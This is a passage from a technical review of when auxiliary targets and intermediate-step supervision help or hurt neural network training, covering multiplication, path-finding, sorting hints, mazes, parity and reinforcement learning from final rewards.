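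Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, worked out how much an extra target should count in a simple case. One network learns to imitate another from labels with random noise, and it has a main output and an extra output that share hidden units. For a linear network with small training steps, the final error on the main task, compared with training on that task alone, is

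1 − ρ² × β(1 − β)/(1 + β),

where ρ measures how similarly the two outputs use the shared units. If ρ is 0, the extra target makes no difference. Otherwise it helps when β is below 1, does nothing at exactly 1, and does harm above 1. The best value is about 0.41, but even then the error falls by at most 17%. The extra label helps because it averages out some of the noise, but a larger β also makes the training steps bigger, which lets more noise in.

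By this formula, the loss weight of 10 that Barrett and colleagues used should have been harmful, although the two weights aren't directly comparable because the losses are different. The theory also covers only the error that noise causes once training has found roughly the right parameters. PGM's labels contain no such noise, and the hard part is finding useful features, which is probably where an extra target helps most. Milanesio and colleagues saw a hint of this benefit in their simulations, where some random initialisations led to a good solution only with an extra target.

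### When it gets in the way

A training target can hurt a model if its labels are wrong for the situation where the model uses them. Lin (2026), in *Revisiting Auxiliary Losses for Conditional Depth Routing*, studied a small language model that saves computation by fully processing only half of the tokens at certain layers, with a component called a gate choosing which ones. Two auxiliary losses trained the gate on labels for how much each token would gain from full processing. Removing both losses improved the model's predictions in all three runs, for both types of gate, and cut training time by about 39%.

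The labels were calculated as if every later layer fully processed all the tokens, but those layers also skipped half of them. Lin suggests that this mismatch caused the harm, but calls it a working hypothesis and lists other explanations that the experiments can't rule out. The improvements were also small, and Lin trained only the model's gates.

Even with correct labels, an extra target may compete with the answer for limited space in the shared features. Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, proves a simple limit:

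total information about all targets ≤ shared capacity + redundancy.

The left side adds up how much the shared features reveal about each target separately. Redundancy measures how much the targets overlap. Suppose the features can hold 10 bits of information and the model has to predict 15 unrelated labels, each equally likely to be yes or no. The features can't carry all 15 bits, so the model can't predict every label accurately. If five of the labels were copies of others, 10 bits would be enough. Khan acknowledges that this measure ignores targets that are useful only in combination, as rules and pictures are in a Raven puzzle.

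If capacity is the problem, a bigger network should help, as it did in *Provenance Networks* (2025), where networks learned two tasks on small images. The smallest networks showed the strongest interference, and a network with about 80 million weights could share up to 48% of them between the tasks with little loss.

Other experiments had the opposite result. In *GlucoPRISM*, training the extra objectives jointly at full weight lowered the score from 65.85 to 60.57. In a network about five times larger, the score fell further, from 65.17 to 57.94. Switching the objectives on also changed some other training settings, so the objectives may not account for the whole drop. A simple lack of capacity doesn't explain Khan's own results either. When 12 emotion labels shared one small add-on to a language model, making the add-on eight times larger didn't improve the predictions. Giving each group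 of similar labels its own add-on did, even when the total size stayed the same.

Researchers often say in such cases that the gradients conflict, meaning that the two losses push the shared weights in opposite directions. *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small transformer that learned both to draw coloured grids from descriptions and to answer questions about them. Across 63 training set-ups, no standard measure of gradient conflict taken a quarter of the way through training reliably predicted final performance. Reducing the conflict directly didn't help either. These results come from a single artificial task, but they are a good reason not to treat gradient conflict as an explanation without further evidence.

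Two objectives can also compete because the easiest way to satisfy one makes the other worse. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), a language model trained only for accuracy solved 53.5% of maths problems, but 35.9% when it also had to meet other objectives. On a programming task, the share of working programs fell from 56.5% to 42.4% while the average program shrank from 73 tokens to 19. Interference depended heavily on the model, as 18 of the 19 maths runs that showed it involved two models from the same family.

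No experiment has properly separated these explanations for RAVEN. Doing so would require experiments on I-RAVEN that change one thing at a time: the encoding without contrastive training or augmented puzzles, then the weight β, then the network size. The amount of data also matters, since PGM has about 29 times as many training puzzles as RAVEN.

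## When do algorithm steps help or hurt as training targets?

Long multiplication has well-known steps, so it is a good test of whether steps are useful as training targets. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers. It got fewer than 1% of new problems right when trained only on questions and answers, but the same architecture got almost all of them right when training included intermediate results.

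The most useful intermediate result is a *running value* for each digit of the answer. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and call them a₀, a₁ and so on for one factor and b₀, b₁ and so on for the other. Then

running value at position k = sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k, plus the carry from position k − 1.

The last digit of the running value is digit k of the answer, and the part in front of it is the next carry. For 12 × 34, the running values are 8, 10 and 4:

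| Position | Digit products | Carry in | Running value | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ones) | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 (tens) | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 (hundreds) | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

From right to left, the digits are 8, 0 and 4, so the answer is 408. The sums get longer with four-digit numbers, where the thousands digit depends on four products of digits and on a carry that six other products can affect.

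### Two ways to teach multiplication

Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 problems. It wrote each answer from right to left, so that each digit came after the ones that affect its carry. With ordinary training, accuracy stopped improving after 13 of 60 passes through the data. By then about 81% of digits were correct, but almost no complete answers were. A 12-layer transformer did no better. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model with two billion parameters levelled off at 95%, so much larger models can get further.

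One solution was to start with written steps between the question and the answer in every training example, then gradually remove them. For 12 × 34, the steps would be the partial products 48 and 360 and their sum, 408. After each pass through the data, the training program deleted eight more tokens from the beginning of the steps, until only the question and the answer were left. The network therefore had to do more and more of the calculation internally. By the end of training, it reached 100% accuracy on 1,000 test problems without writing any steps.

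The other solution used an auxiliary loss and no written steps. Each time the network wrote a digit, a linear formula predicted the running value from the second layer's output, and training added the squared error of that prediction to the usual loss. This gave 99% accuracy.

The written steps multiply a whole number by one digit at a time, while the running values collect digit products column by column. Either set of subgoals was enough for a two-layer network to learn multiplication, so the original network could have represented a solution that ordinary training didn't find.

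### Why the middle digits stall

Bai and colleagues tracked the loss for each digit of the answer during ordinary training. The network quickly learned the ones, tens and leading digits, and later the hundreds digit, but it never learned the four digits between the hundreds digit and the leading digit. Those four were soon the only remaining source of error, so nearly all of the gradient came from them, but their loss still stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network was stuck in a local optimum that lacked the long-range dependencies linking each digit of the answer to all the input digits that affect it.

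The arithmetic may explain why those links are hard to find. The ones digit depends on a single product and the tens digit on three. The leading digit is probably easy because the network has already received all the lower digits during training, so a rough estimate of the product's size is enough to determine it. But a middle digit is the last digit of a long sum, and the network needs every term to predict it reliably. If the network leaves out one product of two random digits, its best guess is right only about 27% of the time. The lower digits of the answer don't reveal the carry either, because a 0 could come from a running value of 10, 20 or 30.

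The running value doesn't have this problem because every digit product adds to it. A network that uses three of the four products will usually be closer to the correct value than one that uses two. In the parity task, the number of ones among the hidden bits has the same advantage over their parity.

To see what the successful network had learned, Bai and colleagues replaced one input digit at a time and measured how the scores for each output digit changed. In the network trained with gradual removal, the middle digits responded to the input digits that should affect them, while the network with ordinary training missed some of these dependencies. A linear formula also recovered the running value much more accurately from the successful network's internal values than from the other network's, even though the successful network was never trained to predict running values.

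The network's attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Heads in the first layer picked out pairs of digits and stored information about their products at different positions in the text. When the network produced a digit, heads in the second layer read from the positions that held the products it needed. For the hundreds digit, for example, they read a₂ × b₀ from one position and a₁ × b₁ and a₀ × b₂ from another. The network trained with the auxiliary loss developed a similar arrangement, along with one head that attended to all the relevant digits at once.

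This shows that a target can lead a network to a method it would not otherwise find. But the target was nearly the whole solution, since anyone who can calculate the running values can multiply. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their auxiliary loss is specific to this task.

### When a step is too large

Written steps don't guarantee success at multiplication. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) trained six-layer transformers to write out their working for all four arithmetic operations. The models wrote out this working throughout training and at test time.

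For 983 × 43, the model split the factors into 900 + 80 + 3 and 40 + 3 and correctly wrote all six partial products: 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9. It then had to write their sum in one step, and wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269. On 1,000 multiplication problems, the best model got 11.2% right, although it solved 93% of additions of two numbers with up to three digits each.

Kasliwal suggests adding the partial products one at a time: 36,000 + 2,700 = 38,700, then 38,700 + 3,200 = 41,900, and so on. Each step would then add only two numbers, which the model can already do when the numbers are short. This is sensible, but Kasliwal didn't test it, and it might not be enough. The same model, which had practised addition only on shorter numbers, got none of 486 four-digit additions right, and the sums here have five digits. Splitting up a calculation helps only if the model can carry out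 each part on the numbers that occur in it.

Division provides better evidence that the size of a step matters. In Kasliwal's early experiments, the model had to guess large multiples of the divisor, which for 3,024 ÷ 6 might mean noticing that 500 × 6 is 3,000. The later version uses the school method:

1. Take 30, divide by 6 to get 5, and keep remainder 0.
2. Bring down the 2, divide by 6 to get 0, and keep remainder 2.
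3. Bring down the 4 to make 24, and divide by 6 to get 4.

The answer is 504, and no step needs more than the multiplication table. On a test of 25 division problems, accuracy rose from 4% to 56%. In a larger test, the model solved 86.7% of problems with a one-digit divisor but only 9.4% of those with a two-digit divisor. We would expect this drop if step size matters, because the table no longer covers the divisions and the model has to estimate how many times a number such as 47 goes into 312.

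The smaller division steps may not account for all of the gain from 4% to 56%. Kasliwal changed both the division steps and the order of the training material, and ran each version only once. A different architecture also reached 20% with the old steps.

### When the hard step comes first

Some sequences have steps that are nearly all easy, and the model still fails. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, showed this with a simple path-finding task. Several paths lead out from a central node, and the model has to write the one that ends at a given goal. Suppose that the paths from node 5 are

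- 5 → 8 → 2 → 9
- 5 → 3 → 7 → 1

and the goal is node 1. The model receives all six connections in random order, together with the start and the goal, and should write 5, 3, 7, 1.

With teacher forcing, the model gets the correct earlier nodes whenever it predicts the next one. After 5 and 3, it only has to find the connection that starts at 3, which leads to 7, and then the one that starts at 7, which leads to 1. It can do this without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

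The only decision is whether to go from 5 to 8 or to 3. To decide, the model has to trace the path back from the goal, from 1 to 7 to 3. If it had to predict the whole path from the question alone, the later nodes would also train it to do this. But with teacher forcing it can predict them by simple lookup, so only the first choice provides a signal for planning, and that signal is too weak. At test time, the model picks a path roughly at random and then follows it perfectly, even when it leads to the wrong end. Bachmann and Nagarajan found this failure in a transformer and in Mamba, a different type of sequence model, even on new problems of the same kind as those in training.

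In the path task, the model never learned the decisive step, so a program that checks the steps and backtracks has no good plan to recover. Such a program could correct many of the answers if the model had learned each step well and failed only because small errors built up over a long chain.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried training without the correct earlier nodes, so the model had to predict the whole path at once. This solved the problem in some settings. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a follow-up study, notes that the method didn't work consistently, though it still counts as evidence that teacher forcing causes the problem.

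In the parity task, teacher forcing helped because each step combines two values already available. In the path task, the first step depends on the entire path, so the tokens of the correct answer are not useful subgoals. Writing the path backwards from the goal would fix this, because each node has only one connection that leads towards the start. A worked solution to a maths problem could have the same flaw if it opens with a clever substitution whose purpose becomes clear only ten lines later.

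### Learning to sort without the steps

A procedure can be a poor training target even if its steps are small and sensibly ordered. Much of the evidence comes from neural algorithmic reasoning, which trains networks to imitate classic algorithms for tasks such as sorting and finding shortest paths. Its standard benchmark, CLRS, covers 30 algorithms and provides labels, called hints, for their intermediate steps. In bubble sort, which repeatedly compares two elements and swaps them if necessary, a hint gives the current order of the list and the two elements to compare next. Researchers usually test the networks on inputs much larger than those in training.

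Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, argue that training a network to predict an algorithm's steps, called hints, can hinder it. They compared two networks trained on insertion sort, which puts elements in place one at a time. The network trained with hints updated its predictions partly in sequence, as the algorithm does. The network trained without hints found nearly all of its final output in the first few steps by working on many elements in parallel. The benchmark's networks can update every element at once, so following a sequential procedure leaves most of that capacity unused.

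The network with hints also had trouble using them to produce its answer. It could predict the algorithm's next step, but its output part made poor use of the intermediate order the hints describe. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest that a network can treat the hints as a separate task. An auxiliary loss for the rules of a Raven puzzle carries the same risk. In multiplication, by contrast, the running value determines the digit almost directly.

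Yandex Research's *Neural algorithmic reasoning without intermediate supervision*, a summary of the same work, gives these scores on the larger test inputs:

| Algorithm | Hints | Hint-ReLIC | No hints | No hints, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 75.3% | 92.7% | 77.3% | 98.7% |
| Bubble sort | 79.9% | 92.9% | 81.3% | 98.7% |
| Quicksort | 70.5% | 93.3% | 71.6% | 98.7% |
| Heapsort | 32.1% | 95.2% | 68.5% | 98.7% |
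| Binary search | 74.6% | 89.7% | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Minimum | 97.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Spanning tree (Kruskal) | 91.2% | 96.0% | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Spanning tree (Prim) | 87.6% | 88.0% | 85.3% | 85.2% |

The basic network did better without hints on seven of the eight algorithms. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but those for heapsort and binary search are large. Heapsort arranges the list in a tree and moves elements in ways that are hard to relate to the final order, which may be why its steps were such poor targets.

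Hint-ReLIC uses the same hints but also trains the network to ignore whatever doesn't matter at the current step. For example, bubble sort compares only two elements at a time, so changing the other elements shouldn't affect what happens next. Hint-ReLIC beat plain hints on every algorithm and raised the heapsort score from 32.1% to 95.2%. The low score with plain hints therefore shows only that predicting heapsort's steps wasn't enough, not that the steps are useless.

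The improved network without hints gets the same score for all four sorting algorithms because, without the steps, they are the same task. It was the best on sorting and finding the minimum, while Hint-ReLIC was better on minimum spanning trees, the lowest-weight sets of links that connect every point in a graph.

The improved network still had help from its designers. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained it to represent two lists similarly at every step if their elements have the same relative order. For example, it should represent the lists 3, 9, 5 and 10, 70, 20 similarly, because any sorting method based on comparisons would treat them identically. This teaches the network which differences between inputs don't matter, without specifying the steps it should take. They also kept the part of the network that would normally predict the hints and feed them back in, but let it learn its own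 intermediate values. They report that this change alone noticeably improved the results, so some earlier comparisons had put networks without hints at a disadvantage.

### Mazes

*When Intermediate Supervision Doesn't Help* (2026) reports a more negative result on mazes. It trained recurrent convolutional networks, which apply the same image-processing layers repeatedly, to follow search strategies based on classic algorithms. The networks learned these strategies and reproduced them on test mazes. But they did worse than networks trained end to end in every generalisation test, and their performance collapsed on mazes with a different topology (the pattern of connections between passages). The study concludes that supervising the procedure doesn't teach principles that transfer and may make networks less flexible.

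End-to-end training can produce a simple procedure in this kind of network. The Alignment Forum post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* plots such a network's output after each step and infers that it works by dead-end filling. A dead end is a cell, other than the start or goal, with only one open neighbour. The network blocks all the dead ends, which creates new ones, and repeats this until only the path is left. This suits the architecture because whether a cell is a dead end depends only on its neighbours, and a convolutional network can check every cell at the same time, whereas a search that explores one route and then backtracks uses only a small part of the maze at each step.

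Dead-end filling works on the training mazes because they have no loops, so there is exactly one route between any two cells. In a maze with a loop, the loop's cells never become dead ends, so the method leaves them all open and can't identify the shorter way around.

Networks trained end to end also have trouble with loops. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) found that existing networks of this kind didn't generalise from mazes without loops to mazes with them. Adding loops to even a tiny fraction of the training mazes improved performance dramatically. The paper suggests that the retrained networks may have learned a different algorithm that can handle loops, but it couldn't identify one. Step labels alone therefore probably don't explain the collapse on new topologies. If all the training mazes lack loops, training doesn't favour a method that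 handles them, with or without step labels.

Extra supervision during the calculation can improve accuracy on mazes if it doesn't specify a search strategy. In *Designing Training Objectives for Iterative Reasoning Agents*, Truong, Chang and colleagues trained networks that repeat the same calculation, and applied a loss after every repetition instead of only the last. This raised exact-match accuracy on mazes by 7.4 percentage points. The network had to produce a readable answer after each repetition, but the loss didn't specify how to improve that answer.

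*Deep Improvement Supervision* (2025) gives small recursive networks a separate target for each round of revision. The targets come from discrete diffusion, a method that corrupts an answer in stages and trains a model to restore it. According to the paper, this made training much simpler and improved generalisation. Making such targets requires only the final answer, so nobody has to choose an algorithm.

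### What the labels cost

If an algorithm already exists, a program can generate the labels for each step with very little effort. Deciding what the labels should contain is harder, and Rodionov and Prokhorenkova point out that designers need to do this separately for every task and algorithm. In CLRS, where these labels are called hints, the network must be able to compute each hint from the previous one in a single round of updates, so the right size for a step depends on the network. Hints that suit a graph network may have to be redesigned for another architecture, such as a transformer.

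The labels also need to be consistent with one another. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) gives an example from a set of 1,000 training mazes, each 30 by 30 cells. An earlier program had flipped and rotated every maze along with its shortest path to get more data. The new path was still a shortest path, but many mazes have several. The original labels all followed the same rule for breaking ties, and the flipped and rotated labels violated it.

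Accuracy was 84.6% without the extra mazes and 11.7% with them. When the researchers recalculated each path with the original rule, the same type of network reached 94.5%. The test labels also follow that rule, so the network trained on inconsistent labels may still have found many valid paths that didn't match them.

These labels are final answers, and labels for steps can be inconsistent in even more ways. Two people solving the same equation may simplify it in different orders, and two correct programs may visit the cells of a maze in different orders. If the labels mix such choices and the model can't tell which one to expect, it has to predict something the input doesn't determine.

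### Conditions for useful steps

*Each step has to be small enough for the model and depend on information the model already has.* A designer can test this by training the model on one step at a time with correct inputs. Kasliwal's model would fail this test when adding six partial products, and the path-finding model would fail it at the first node. Average accuracy over all steps could hide the problem, because a model that gets every node right except the first looks very accurate during training.

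*The procedure should suit the architecture.* Whether it does is harder to predict. Sorting one element at a time suits a person or an ordinary program but not a network that updates all elements at once. The fit can be checked by training the same network without step labels, keeping its structure as similar as possible. Gradually removing the steps is a compromise when they help at first but the finished model shouldn't have to follow them. However, the multiplication study tested this only on a task where the steps were already a good fit.

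The algorithm also has to work on the test inputs. Designers can check this before training by running it on those inputs. If dead-end filling can't solve a maze with loops, a network that imitates it perfectly can't either.

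## Can a learner find the right steps by itself?

In most of the experiments so far, people chose the steps, either by naming a puzzle's rules or by writing out an algorithm. When nobody can do this, the learner has to find the steps itself from final answers. Its success depends largely on whether a partly correct solution scores better than a completely wrong one.

### Answers that reward part of the solution

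Suppose every bit is +1 or −1, so that the product of several bits gives their parity. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of three hidden bits in a string of d bits:

- x₁x₂x₃
- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

A two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent needs more examples to learn three-bit parity than to learn the same function with two simpler terms added. With those terms, it can learn from a number of examples proportional to d, the number of input bits. The extra terms don't help a method that only fits weights to fixed features, which needs on the order of d³ examples for either function.

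In the second function, the answer is correlated with x₁, so the network learns to use that bit first. A hidden unit that already responds to x₁ then reacts differently to x₂ depending on x₁, so the gradient for its weight on x₂ now includes the average of the answer times x₁x₂. That average is 1 because of the second term, while the average of the answer times x₂ alone is 0. The network can therefore use x₁ to find x₂, and then use both to find x₃. With x₁x₂x₃, no single bit or pair of bits is correlated with the answer, so the network has no simpler part to learn first.

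In a simulation with 100-bit strings and a four-term function, the network learned the terms one after another, from shortest to longest.

The general condition is the merged-staircase property. A function has it if its terms can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new bit. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has the property, because all four bits occur alone before the last term combines them. But x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ lacks it, because the second term introduces two new bits. The weights on x₂ and x₃ each depend on the other to grow, and both start close to zero.

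Abbe and colleagues prove that a number of examples proportional to d is never enough to learn a function without this property, but is enough for nearly every function with it. One exception is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. Swapping bit 1 with bit 2 and bit 3 with bit 4 leaves this function unchanged, so the network can't learn which bits belong together. The proofs cover only two-layer networks that receive each example once. Later work also considers functions that introduce several bits at once, and *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) defines a function's leap complexity as the smallest k for which its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most k new bits.

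The simpler terms help because they are part of the answer. A designer would have to know the first two hidden bits to add x₁ + x₁x₂ to the answers of a parity task, and could use that knowledge to write step labels.

### Progress hidden by a flat loss curve

Plain parity has no such terms, but networks can still learn it when the hidden set is small. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues tested 15 network configurations on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two to four hidden bits. With a suitable learning rate, every configuration solved every task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. In most cases, the loss hardly changed for a long time and then fell quickly.

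Training does not seem to succeed through a random search that eventually gets lucky. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million trials did. Runs from the same starting weights took similar amounts of time, even when they used different examples. Making the network wider stopped helping beyond a certain point, whereas a wider random search would keep getting faster.

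Barak and colleagues show that the first gradient already contains weak information about the hidden set. A single unit whose weights all start at 1 is active when most of the bits are +1. If there are five bits and two of them are hidden, the unit's gradient has size 3/16 for each hidden position and 1/16, in the opposite direction, for each of the others. The gradient is larger for the hidden positions, even though neither hidden bit on its own is correlated with the answer, because the unit's activity depends on all the bits together.

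The difference shrinks as strings get longer and hidden sets get larger. Detecting it takes roughly n^(k−1) examples for n bits with k of them hidden. Ignoring constants, that is about 900 examples for three hidden bits out of 30, and 27,000 for four. This is consistent with the earlier lower bounds, which rule out efficient learning only when the hidden set grows with the string.

While the loss is flat, the weights on the hidden positions slowly move away from the others, so the largest change in any weight since the start of training reveals progress that the loss doesn't. Barak and colleagues prove that, for an idealised network, the error rate is at least 49% for almost all of the training time. A flat loss curve therefore doesn't show whether training has failed or would succeed with more time.

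A deeper network reached near-perfect accuracy when all its layers learned together, but did no better than chance when they were trained one at a time. An early layer can therefore learn something useful even if its output doesn't help predict the answer until later layers combine it with other information.

### Which steps a final reward reinforces

A language model can write down its steps, so reinforcement learning can compare different attempts at a problem. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) analyses a simple version of this. At each step, the model picks one of a fixed set of skills, and the chosen skill writes one token. A checker accepts or rejects the final result, and training makes the choices in accepted attempts more likely.

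Whether training reinforces a choice depends on its *task-advantage ratio*:

ratio = chance of success if the model makes this choice / chance of success if it doesn't.

If the model succeeds 60% of the time when it adds two numbers at step 3 and 40% of the time when it does something else there, the ratio of success rates for adding is 1.5. The average update is proportional to 1 − 1/ratio, multiplied by factors that are never negative, so training reinforces a choice if its ratio is above 1 and suppresses it if the ratio is below 1. The checker doesn't assess the step itself, so training reinforces a wrong step if it leads to accepted answers more often than the alternatives do.

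Barzilai and colleagues prove that a model learns the correct sequence if the correct choice at every step has a ratio of at least 1 + α, every wrong choice has a ratio below 1, and both remain true as the model improves. They also prove that the number of updates grows with the square of the sequence's length, apart from a logarithmic factor, and with 1 + 1/α, so learning is slow when α is small.

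The advantage stays constant in tasks where each mistake reduces the chance of success by a fixed factor. If every wrong step halves that chance, the correct choice at each step is twice as likely to lead to success as a wrong one, whether the chain has ten steps or a hundred. Barzilai and colleagues think many real reasoning problems are like this, because language models sometimes recover from a mistake.

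Parity is at the other extreme. The model reads d bits from left to right and decides whether to include each one in a running parity or ignore it. At first, it decides at random. A correct decision about one bit helps only if the other d − 1 decisions are also correct, which happens once in 2^(d−1) attempts. The answer is then always right, but with any mistake it is right only half the time. The two chances of success are therefore

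- ½ × (1 + 1/2^(d−1)) after a correct decision;
- ½ after a wrong one.

Their ratio is 1 + 1/2^(d−1), so α is 1/2^(d−1). For four bits, the ratio is 1.125. For 30 bits, it exceeds 1 by only about two billionths, so learning takes an enormous number of updates. Each step is still as simple as in the earlier experiments with step labels, so a subgoal can be easy to learn from labels but almost impossible to find from final rewards.

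### When training settles on the wrong steps

A bad starting point can lead to failure even in a tiny task. In an example by Barzilai and colleagues, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model adds two tokens, each also 1 or 2. The checker accepts 1, 1 after either prompt, accepts 2, 2 only after the prompt 1, and rejects every other pair.

Let p be the probability that the model writes 1 at each step. If it writes 1 at one step, it succeeds when the other token is also 1, which has probability p. If it writes 2, it succeeds only when the other token is 2 and the prompt is 1, which has probability (1 − p)/2. The task-advantage ratio for writing 1 is therefore

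p ÷ ((1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 − p).

This is greater than 1 when p is above 1/3. The table shows two starting points on either side of that threshold:

| Starting p | Ratio for writing 1 | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 33.5% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 1.33 | 34.0% | 100% |

The two models start with almost the same success rate, but the first learns to write 2 every time. Its success rate rises during training, so someone who monitors only the reward would think training is working. A label for either step would reveal the problem immediately.

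The overall success rate is p² + (1 − p)²/2, which is lowest at p = 1/3. Training raises p if it starts above 1/3 and lowers it if it starts below. The proof assumes very large batches, but simulations with batches of 256 gave the same result.

### What the theory leaves out

In this theory, the skills already exist and training only changes how often the model selects them. Each skill always gives the same output for the same input, and the chain has a fixed length. The choice of skill depends on the step number but not on the problem, so the model learns one sequence of skills and uses it for every prompt. A real solver would have to choose skills to suit the problem, such as factoring for one equation and substitution for another.

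The number of updates also excludes failed attempts, which can far outnumber successful ones. For simplicity, Barzilai and colleagues train only on successful attempts and let the model retry each prompt until it succeeds. In a task with 20 steps and two choices at each, where a single mistake always leads to failure, the correct choices have an infinite ratio. The theorem implies that the model learns this task in few updates, but a model that chooses at random succeeds only about once in a million attempts, so a high ratio is not enough if success is too rare to observe.

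Measuring the ratio in real language models is still an open problem, so experiments can test only the broader prediction that success depends on what the model already does well.

### Reasoning in hidden states

Some models reason without writing words. They produce lists of numbers, called hidden states, and use them as input for the next step. This method, known as latent chain of thought, should in principle let a model learn whatever steps work best.

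Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested whether final answers are enough to teach this. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on an enlarged set of primary-school maths problems. The best accuracy for each method was:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reasoning steps | 18.7% |
| Hidden steps, final answers only | 18.3% |
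| Hidden steps that gradually replace written ones | 31.2% |
| The same, plus recovering each written step from the hidden state | 39.1% |
| Written steps | 43.1% |

When the model was trained only on final answers, the hidden steps didn't help at all. The gradient was strongest at the first hidden step and much weaker at later ones, so the later steps received little training. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut that relied on the early steps and hardly used the rest.

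The third method starts with written solutions and replaces one step at a time with hidden states, while the model still learns to write the remaining steps. Bai and colleagues taught multiplication in much the same way, by gradually removing written steps. Adding the hidden states gradually without the written steps reached only 18.7% accuracy, so the gradual schedule alone doesn't explain the improvement. The improvement also depended on resetting the optimiser at each stage, without which accuracy fell from 31.2% to 24.7%.

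Accuracy also depended on the type of extra target. Training each hidden state to match a fixed numerical summary of the written step lowered accuracy to 23.2%. Training a decoder to recover the step's text from the hidden state raised it to 34.9%, or 39.1% with two hidden states per step.

These results cover one small model and one kind of problem, so larger models might still learn useful hidden steps from answers alone. Training also used the gradient of the correct answer, whereas the theory of Barzilai and colleagues covers reinforcement learning. Still, written reasoning has an advantage as a starting point, because a pretrained language model has already learned from many written explanations but has had no comparable training with hidden states.

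### Learning to check steps from a single verdict

Feedback on the final result alone can improve written reasoning about individual steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge solutions. The model reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes down its reasoning, labels each step as valid or invalid, and gives an overall verdict. It receives a reward only if that overall verdict is correct.

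One problem is to evaluate 0 raised to a very large positive power. The proposed solution gets 1 by applying the rule that any positive integer to the power of 0 is 1. A model that checks this step can notice that the solution mixes up the base and the exponent. Checking steps makes a correct verdict more likely, so training on verdicts can reinforce this checking.

Fan and colleagues give a lower limit on how much information the written reasoning contains about which steps are correct:

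information about steps ≥ initial uncertainty − uncertainty from errors − leftover uncertainty.

The first term is how uncertain the verdict is before the model writes its reasoning. The second grows with the model's error rate until that rate reaches 50%. The third is how uncertain the verdict would still be if someone knew which steps were valid. Suppose the first term is one bit, as for a fair coin, and the third is 0.1 bits. If the model's verdict is wrong 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits, so the reasoning contains at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits of information about the steps.

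This guarantee is weak. A yes-or-no verdict contains at most one bit of information, while identifying the first mistake among eight equally likely positions takes three bits. Reasoning that consisted only of "this solution is wrong" could satisfy the bound without checking any step, because the verdict itself gives some information about the steps. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the model can locate errors.

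Fan and colleagues tested this on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there isn't one. They trained on only 3,200 solutions, each with a label for the final result. One four-billion-parameter model improved from 63.8 to 77.7, and a version trained to reason at greater length improved from 60.3 to 85.2. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 without this training. Two earlier methods that also learned from final labels, but without written reasoning, scored at most 45.3, even with 197,000 solutions.

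Training helped the first model much more when it wrote out its reasoning before giving labels. Its ProcessBench score rose by 13.9 points, compared with just 0.7 points when Fan and colleagues asked for labels only. The labels-only version started with a lower score and its answers varied very little, so training had few different attempts to compare.

The method worked less well on tasks where a model uses tools or searches for information, raising average accuracy at finding the first error by 2.5 to 5.4 points. An attempt can fail because the model never looked something up, even if each action it took was reasonable, so the final result is weaker evidence about individual steps.

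Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at judging whether a solution was wrong, but its ability to find the errors peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues think it learned a shortcut for making these judgments. A version that had first learned from the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, improved at both. As in the three-token example, the same kind of reward led to different steps from different starting points.

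### New skills or better use of old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models new ways to reason or only makes existing ones more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tests this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than the original models when k was small but lower when k was large. The paper concludes that the original models could already produce the reasoning the trained models used.

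A made-up example shows how this can happen. A model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 5%. After training, it solves A in 95% of attempts but never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 17.5% to 47.5%. With 100 attempts, though, the original model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained one will solve only A.

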